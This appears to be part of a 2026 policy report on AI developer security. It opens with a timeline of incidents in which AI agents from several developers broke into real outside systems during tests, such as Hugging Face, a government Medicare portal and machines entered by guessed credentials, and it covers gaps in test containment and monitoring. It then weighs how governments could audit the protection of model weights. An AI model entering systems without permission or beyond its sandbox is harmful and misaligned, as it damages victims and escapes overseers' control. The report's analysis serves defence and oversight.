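The table gives the known dates, with the time since the incident in brackets. A blank cell means that the date is unknown.

| Case | Incident | Developer learned of it | Victim or government told | Made public | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (7 days) | 20 July (7 days) | 16 July by Hugging Face (3 days), 21 July by OpenAI (8 days) | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own agents |
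| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | | 29 July | | Early August | Irregular |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July (about 3 months for the earliest) | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August (about 7 months) | By 9 September | 9 September (about 8 months) | Anthropic |
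| Google | May | Late July (2–3 months) | | 18 September (about 4 months) | Irregular or Google |
| Meta | | Late July, presumably | | Early August | Irregular, presumably |

The date for Anthropic's fourth incident comes from Infosecurity Magazine. Google's entry lists two possible finders because The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google detected the incidents itself, while Irregular says it notified the developers. Both accounts may be right if Google and Irregular were each searching their own records in July.

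Anthropic started contacting victims three days after it discovered the first incidents, while OpenAI took at least 29 days in the Medicare case. Both companies set their own timetable, but most of the delay in each case came before the company noticed the incidents. If the law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner but still 57 days after the event. Monitoring agents while they work could save far more time than a stricter deadline.

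A deadline also does not ensure that the right officials see the report. Services Australia took five days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate and nine to tell the AI Safety Institute. A single office receiving such reports around the clock would have prevented most of that delay.

OpenAI informed the Australian government because the government was the victim, not because it supervised the company. In the Hugging Face case, law enforcement agencies heard from the victim. The British government learned more directly, because its AI Security Institute was running tests itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during one of these tests. The test alerted the government to the problem but did not prevent it, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

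### What an outside assessment might have found

An assessor could probably have found the open internet connection in Irregular's environments by trying to reach an ordinary website from a test machine before the test began. Anthropic lists checks on internet access, live monitoring and closer reading of logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Checking whether the invented target companies shared names with real ones would also have helped, since at least one did.

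But the assessor would have had to look beyond the developer's network, because the environments belonged to a contractor. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. They might have given different answers if the assessor had asked each of them separately whether the machines could reach the internet.

In April, Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had used its restricted Mythos model through a contractor's systems, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). An assessor could check who has access to such systems, although Jungco does not establish whether a check would have stopped this group.

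OpenAI's technical report describes many test environments sharing one credential, which an assessor might well have questioned. An assessor who asked in early July what had happened after the last few alerts would also have learned that staff had let a suspicious test continue and that a warning from May had not reached the people who needed it.

The previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited would have been much harder to find. A checklist would have missed them, and a penetration test might have found one only if the testers were about as skilled and persistent as the agents. ComplexDiscovery draws a similar distinction between OpenAI's containment failure and the other developers' mistakes, such as faulty configuration.

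Tests of the models' behaviour would probably not have given enough warning either. Anthropic's own pre-release checks did not reveal misconduct this severe. The company had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet.

The flaw in the Medicare portal was in the government's own system, so a penetration test of the portal might have found it, but an assessment of OpenAI would not have. An assessor at OpenAI could still have asked how quickly the company would notice an agent entering a website without permission, and in June the correct answer would have been several weeks.

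### Incidents that remain unknown

These cases are too few to show how long a typical delay lasts, and they are not independent. Most of the known incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta involved the same contractor and a similar fault. Irregular argued that the cases already public were not materially separate incidents, though a critic quoted in The Record replied that a shared cause does not make them one incident. For measuring delays, the cases are close to a single observation because nearly all of them were discovered during the same round of reviews in late July.

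Many more incidents have no public dates. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI was still reviewing tests dating back to November 2025. If that review finds more old incidents, the average delay will rise, even if OpenAI now reports new ones within hours.

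A developer that searches thoroughly for incidents also looks worse than one that never searches. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it looked again. A company that keeps poor logs, or does not read them, may truthfully tell a government that it knows of no incidents.

The incidents show a lot about how developers isolate and monitor their models, but much less about how they protect model weights from theft. No one has disclosed a theft of weights in any of these cases. Like other incident reports, the companies' accounts also reveal little about weaknesses that nobody has exploited.

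## How could governments assess AI developers' security?

A government needs someone to examine the systems that store a model's weights to find out how easily a spy could copy them, and the developer has to give that person access. Mitch and colleagues, writing for RAND, describe four ways the United States could strengthen developers' security, three of which include a formal outside check. They drew on security rules in other American industries and on 17 interviews with federal officials, AI companies and security experts between January and March 2025.

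### Four options

The strictest option is a law with binding standards. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator, and each developer would register its models and report how much computing power it used to train them. The study suggests these thresholds as an example:

- **Above 10²⁶ calculations:** the developer plans its defences against nation-states and undergoes regular audits and government penetration tests.
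- **From 10²³ to 10²⁶:** it meets a baseline standard and undergoes a yearly audit.
- **Below 10²³:** it meets a baseline standard and certifies this itself.

Inspectors would interview staff, go through the training process and compare the company's security plan with what they found. Every quarter, companies would report smaller events, such as attempted break-ins, and how long they took to detect them. Detection times would be useful to a regulator because most of the delay in the 2026 incidents came before the developer noticed anything.

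A company that fell short would get a deadline for repairs, such as 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Fines for a critical violation would start at $10 million and might grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach that cap ($400 million) after 78 days. The fines would then stop growing, but the regulator could also halt the company's training runs.

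Under the second option, federal agencies would buy AI only from authorised developers. Officials would decide how sensitive the planned use was. The developer would then hire an accredited assessor to test its security, and submit a security plan. Authorisation might last two years, with regular scans and audits during that time. Federal agencies already use several frontier models through approved cloud services, but that approval does not require the full set of controls where developers build the models. The new scheme would also cover those places, but a developer with no federal customers could ignore it.

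Under the third option, an industry consortium would write the standards, accredit auditors and publish a list of certified models. A member that didn't fix its faults could lose its certificate, but a company with poor security could choose not to join. The electricity and payment card industries have similar schemes. According to Mitch and colleagues, enforcement in both depends on powers that the government authorises, and an AI consortium would have no such powers.

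The last option is self-regulation with government help, such as threat intelligence, technical standards and security tests. Under this option, nobody would check every company against a common standard. In 2026, the United States is closest to this option, because CAISI tests models by agreement and the White House accord has no legal force.

Mitch and colleagues rate the four options as follows:

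| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, because the three formal schemes are hypothetical and nobody can yet measure how well they work. The burden of industry certification, for example, is low in the table but moderate in a more detailed comparison in the same study. The high security rating for binding standards also assumes detailed technical rules that did not exist in 2025. The RAND team compared 126 protective measures with existing standards and found gaps in the standards, including one for software that tests a company's security by repeatedly trying to steal its weights.

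The evidence for outside checks in general is firmer. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The US health department also found widespread failures when it began to audit organisations that had assessed themselves. A government can therefore be fairly confident that outside checks work better than self-assessment, but less confident that federal authorisation would work better than industry certification.

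### Five security levels

An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five levels of protection, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest), and suggests defences for each. The binding scheme's baseline would roughly match Level 3, and its tougher requirements against nation-states would aim for Levels 3 and 4. The federal purchasing scheme would reserve Level 5 for models that handle secret material.

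An agency could use the levels as a common scale for comparing companies. Stating that a developer has reached Level 3 but not Level 4 also reveals much less to a thief than listing its missing defences. But a company can install every recommended defence and configure one of them badly, so the agency still needs somebody to test the defences.

### Government red teams

Several large developers already run or hire red teams, but a government team can add knowledge of how foreign intelligence services work. The Defense Department's Cyber Assessment Program, for example, uses classified reports from intelligence agencies to make its simulated attacks more realistic. Its testers can copy techniques such as "living off the land", in which an intruder uses the network's own administrative tools to avoid notice.

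Basing a security test on intelligence ties the vulnerability estimate in the risk formula to a particular attacker. A commercial test may show that a company can stop a competent criminal, while an intelligence-based test could show whether it can stop the methods a certain foreign service used last year. The test would not cover methods that the service has yet to try or that intelligence agencies have missed.

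Secrecy can make the results harder to use. If the testers broke in with a technique known only from a secret source, they may not be able to explain it to engineers who lack security clearance. For threat intelligence, Mitch and colleagues suggest giving some employees clearance or writing a "tearline", a declassified extract that leaves out the source. Either could also work for test results.

Government teams can also test for longer than commercial teams, whose tests typically last two or three months. A longer test can find weaknesses that a shorter one would miss. CISA's red team once spent eight months testing a federal civilian agency, imitating a skilled nation-state attacker. It broke in, compromised the network and looked for routes into other systems.

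Few government teams are available for such work. One team would take four years to test all six companies that signed the White House accord if each test lasted eight months. Government red teams already struggle to keep staff and meet the Defense Department's demand, and CISA's red team lost people after efficiency reviews in early 2025. With one or two teams, a government could pick one company at random each year for a long test and rely on private testers for the others.

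Companies may not want the government's testers. They worry about intellectual property, customers' data and disruption, and may fear that any weakness the testers find will bring more scrutiny. The Commerce Department gave them some reason for that fear in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models over a security concern.

### Starting with a purple team

Mitch and colleagues propose a purple-team exercise as an interim step, because the company's defenders can watch everything the testers do. It might run like this:

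1. Both sides agree on the goals, the systems that are off limits and who may see the findings.
2. The testers tell the defenders which technique they are about to use, then try it.
3. Together they check whether the company's monitoring recorded the attack and raised an alarm.
4. The defenders adjust their systems, and the testers try again.

In a purple-team exercise, the company gets immediate help and the agency learns which defences work, but neither learns whether staff would respond properly to an attack they weren't expecting. At OpenAI in June 2026, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. A purple-team exercise might have shown that the tool worked without revealing the problem with the staff's response. A government would still need to run an unannounced red-team test later.

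Neither kind of test would show whether an employee works for a foreign intelligence service. The RAND team suggests that developers could submit the names of people in sensitive jobs to a federal agency, which would search government databases and answer only "pass" or "fail". No private assessor can search those databases. But the agency could wrongly fail people because of out-of-date records, and strict vetting might drive away foreign researchers.

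### The terms of disclosure

Before testing begins, the company will want to know what the agency may do with the findings. Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised this with a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. *The AI Security Landscape* called for clear guidance on how agencies treat sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when the public might obtain it.

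CISA (2025) has published a playbook for sharing information about weaknesses and incidents in AI systems, which covers legal protections and what the agency does with the information. A company that lets testers near its weights would probably want a contract as well, since the laws of 2002 and 2015 may not cover everything they see. Past programmes suggest eight terms:

| Term | What the agreement could say | Reason |
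|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agency uses the findings only to judge how well the company protects its weights and to help it repair faults. | DHS invited owners to submit assessments before deciding how to use them. |
| Recipients | Only named officials see the findings, unless the company agrees in writing. | Every new reader is another possible source of a leak. |
| Storage | Detailed records stay at the company. | An intruder broke into the chemical programme's reporting system. |
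| Retention | The agency deletes its notes after two years and keeps a summary. | That break-in came six months after the programme's law expired. |
| Enforcement | The agency does not penalise faults that the company repairs on time. | Fear of a fine can discourage testing. |
| Repairs | The company has 30 days for critical faults and 90 for others. | It could otherwise disclose a fault and leave it. |
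| Feedback | The agency delivers results within 30 days and later explains how it used them. | Many owners waited months for results from DHS. |
| Imminent danger | The agency can alert named authorities at once. | Confidentiality should not delay the response to a theft. |

The promise on enforcement is hard to make credible because an agency can make promises only for itself. If CAISI signed the agreement, another office in the Commerce Department might not feel bound by it. The agreement should therefore cover at least the whole department, though a law would be safer.

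The testers may also find an unknown flaw in software that the company bought. The government could put the flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) and decide to keep it secret. To prevent this from delaying a repair, the agreement should leave the company free to tell the manufacturer.

The exception for imminent danger has to be narrow, or it will undermine the other promises. California's 24-hour reporting rule might not cover a theft of model weights, so the agreement should list a theft in progress separately. An old password that nobody has used would be treated as a fault to repair rather than an emergency.

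### An invented assessment

A developer might keep the weights of an unreleased model in one data centre, in a 1-terabyte (1,000-gigabyte) file that it believes 12 employees can read. If the storage system can send no more than 100 gigabytes a day over the main internet link, a thief would need ten days to copy the whole file, and the defenders would have time to notice. RAND's researchers recommend pilot projects to test such limits, because existing standards do not cover them.

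A government team and the company's defenders carry out a six-week purple-team exercise. They find three faults:

- 31 accounts can read the file, and one of them belongs to a former contractor.
- A backup internet link has no limit. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the weights in about 13 minutes.
- An unknown flaw in the storage software lets an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers.

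The testers try ten routes to the weights and succeed on four. After the repairs, they succeed on one. A real attacker would look for the route that works, so the chance of a theft hasn't necessarily fallen from 40% to 10%.

The table shows where the information goes:

| Subject | What the agency's testers see on site | What leaves the building | What enters the sector-wide estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
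| Access to weights | Names and accounts | "Too many accounts; repaired" | One more developer with this fault |
| Internet links | A map of the network and its settings | "One link without a limit; repaired" | One more developer with this fault |
| Storage software | The flaw and how to exploit it | Details, from the company to the manufacturer; a note to the agency that it sent them | Nothing |
| Attack routes | Every step of each attempt | "Four of ten succeeded; one of ten after repairs" | Nothing |
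| Overall security | All the evidence above | "Level 2 before repairs, Level 3 afterwards" | Both levels, without the company's name |

The limits on purpose and recipients also have to cover what the testers remember.

The company can close the contractor's account the same day. It has 30 days to put a limit on the backup link, and the testers return to check. If it misses the deadline, it loses its protection from penalties for that fault. If the testers had seen someone copying the file during the exercise, they could have alerted the authorities at once.

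Suppose there are ten frontier AI developers, six agree to an assessment, and four of the six have a link without a limit. Then between four and eight of the ten have this fault (40% to 80%), which is enough for the agency to warn all ten about backup links. NSA and CISA did something similar in October 2023, when they published common security mistakes from several red-team assessments without naming the organisations.

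Publishing the totals would be riskier with so few companies. If the agency announced that five of the six had the fault, the company without it would know that all the others had it. Pooling encrypted figures would not help, because the total would still reveal this. The agency could publish its advice and keep the count confidential.

### Trusted third parties

Some developers may trust an independent organisation more than the government. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers send such an organisation their sensitive documents through encrypted transfers or other secure tools that auditors already use. The organisation could agree to keep its review confidential, which might make developers more open. The proposal concerns models that companies use internally, not the theft of weights, but an independent organisation could hold the network map and attack records from the hypothetical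 assessment in the same way and give the government its conclusions.

According to Charnock and colleagues, an outside organisation, METR, has already examined the strongest internal models at four rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for a single assessment of the risks from internal use. An organisation with this access can compare companies in more detail than a government that sees only summaries.

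If the third party stored files from several developers, it would again create a collection worth stealing, though it could avoid this by reading the files at each company. The third party also sees only what its contract allows. For example, when OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, it limited them to a week.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to verify a developer's reports without access to its models and systems. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because their published safety frameworks create a record that others can use if a claim later proves false. That probably discourages lies that are likely to be discovered, but it does less to discourage a false claim about a backup link that nobody outside the company will inspect. A government that relies on a third party should therefore have a say in what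 the third party examines and make sure that the third party can run its own tests.

### An information-sharing centre

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets companies in one industry exchange warnings about attacks and weaknesses. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one devoted to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, DHS, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director were supposed to establish it. In February 2026, a senior CISA official said talks were continuing and he didn't know when they would finish (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

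Mitch and colleagues give an example of how developers and the government could exchange information:

1. Intelligence agencies learn that somebody is sending AI laboratories fraudulent emails to steal passwords. They write a declassified warning.
2. A lead agency passes the warning to the laboratories.
3. Each laboratory looks for signs of the campaign and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
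4. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the names and shares the results with the intelligence agencies. It sends more details to the laboratories that found something.

The negative replies would be useful, because without them the agency couldn't tell a laboratory that had found nothing from one that hadn't looked. The exchange would mainly improve estimates of the threat. It would reveal a weakness only where the emails had worked.

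The administration has moved faster on weaknesses in other companies' software. In July 2026, it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about flaws discovered by AI, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This appears to be the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage Gold Eagle, which checks reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps software makers and users fix the flaws faster. Gold Eagle may make a dam's control software safer, but the government will learn little from it about how an AI developer protects its model weights.

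Developers may not want another centre. Meserole told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The RAND team recommends checking demand first. It cites a 2019 survey of security staff whose organisations used threat intelligence, in which only 17% named such centres as their main source.

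The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government clearinghouses do not deliver useful information in time and that the new one extends state control over AI. It also argues that the legal obstacles to sharing information are a myth, because US agencies have said for two decades that legitimate exchanges do not break antitrust law.

But companies have other legal worries. ANCHOR-CI, a new DHS forum for infrastructure operators, lacks legal protections that its predecessor offered. Health-ISAC's security chief says in *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* that industry leaders had relied on those protections to discuss vulnerabilities candidly. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the president's AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and discussed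 how infrastructure operators could disclose weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

### Assessors who get too close

An assessor who visits the same few companies for years may adopt their view of security, or hope to work for one of them. Each formal scheme is vulnerable to this problem, known as capture. The regulator under binding standards would develop from CAISI, which already has the job of defending American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Developers would choose their own assessors under the federal purchasing scheme and help write the rules under industry certification.

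Replacing assessors often would reduce the danger, but chemical companies spoke most openly to inspectors they had known for years. It might be better to keep the regular assessor and have a second team repeat the test each year at one company, again chosen by lot. If the second team reached the weights by a simple route that the first had missed, the agency would have reason to doubt the first team's other results. As in Gujarat, a central fund could also pay private assessors a fixed fee, so that they would not depend on the companies they test.

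### A government that cannot act

A government may lack the staff to understand what it learns, or the power to act on it. The White House has left CISA, whose red team could carry out some of these tests, out of public discussions of its AI task force, as Geller (2026) reported in October in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later, experts told Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that without CISA the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. CISA still has some role in AI security, since it helps to run Gold Eagle.

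The harder problem is that officials cannot order a developer to make repairs under a voluntary agreement. If the invented developer refused to limit its backup link because it thought the limit would slow its research, officials could take the matter to the company's board or stop buying its products, but they could not force the change. This is a good argument for binding standards. Even without them, a government that knows the weights are easy to steal can prepare for a theft, for example by strengthening the systems that a thief might attack with the model.

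An agency should not collect details that it has no staff to read, because they could still leak. If it can analyse only two full assessments a year, it should request only those two and ask the other companies for summaries.

### Small developers

A $3 million assessment would equal 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that earns $30 billion, but 6% for one that earns $50 million. American start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already complain that security rules for defence contractors keep them out of the market, according to Mitch and colleagues.

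Lighter duties for models trained with less computing power would help small companies, and so would free tests, which NSA and CISA already offer to some private companies. But a small company's few engineers would still have to spend time with the testers. Large developers might also write standards that suit their own systems, especially in an industry consortium, unless smaller companies had a real say in them.

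A spy will probably try the company with the weakest defences first, and that could be a developer with 40 employees whose model is as capable as its larger rivals'. The government would do better to pay for such a company's assessment than to exempt it.
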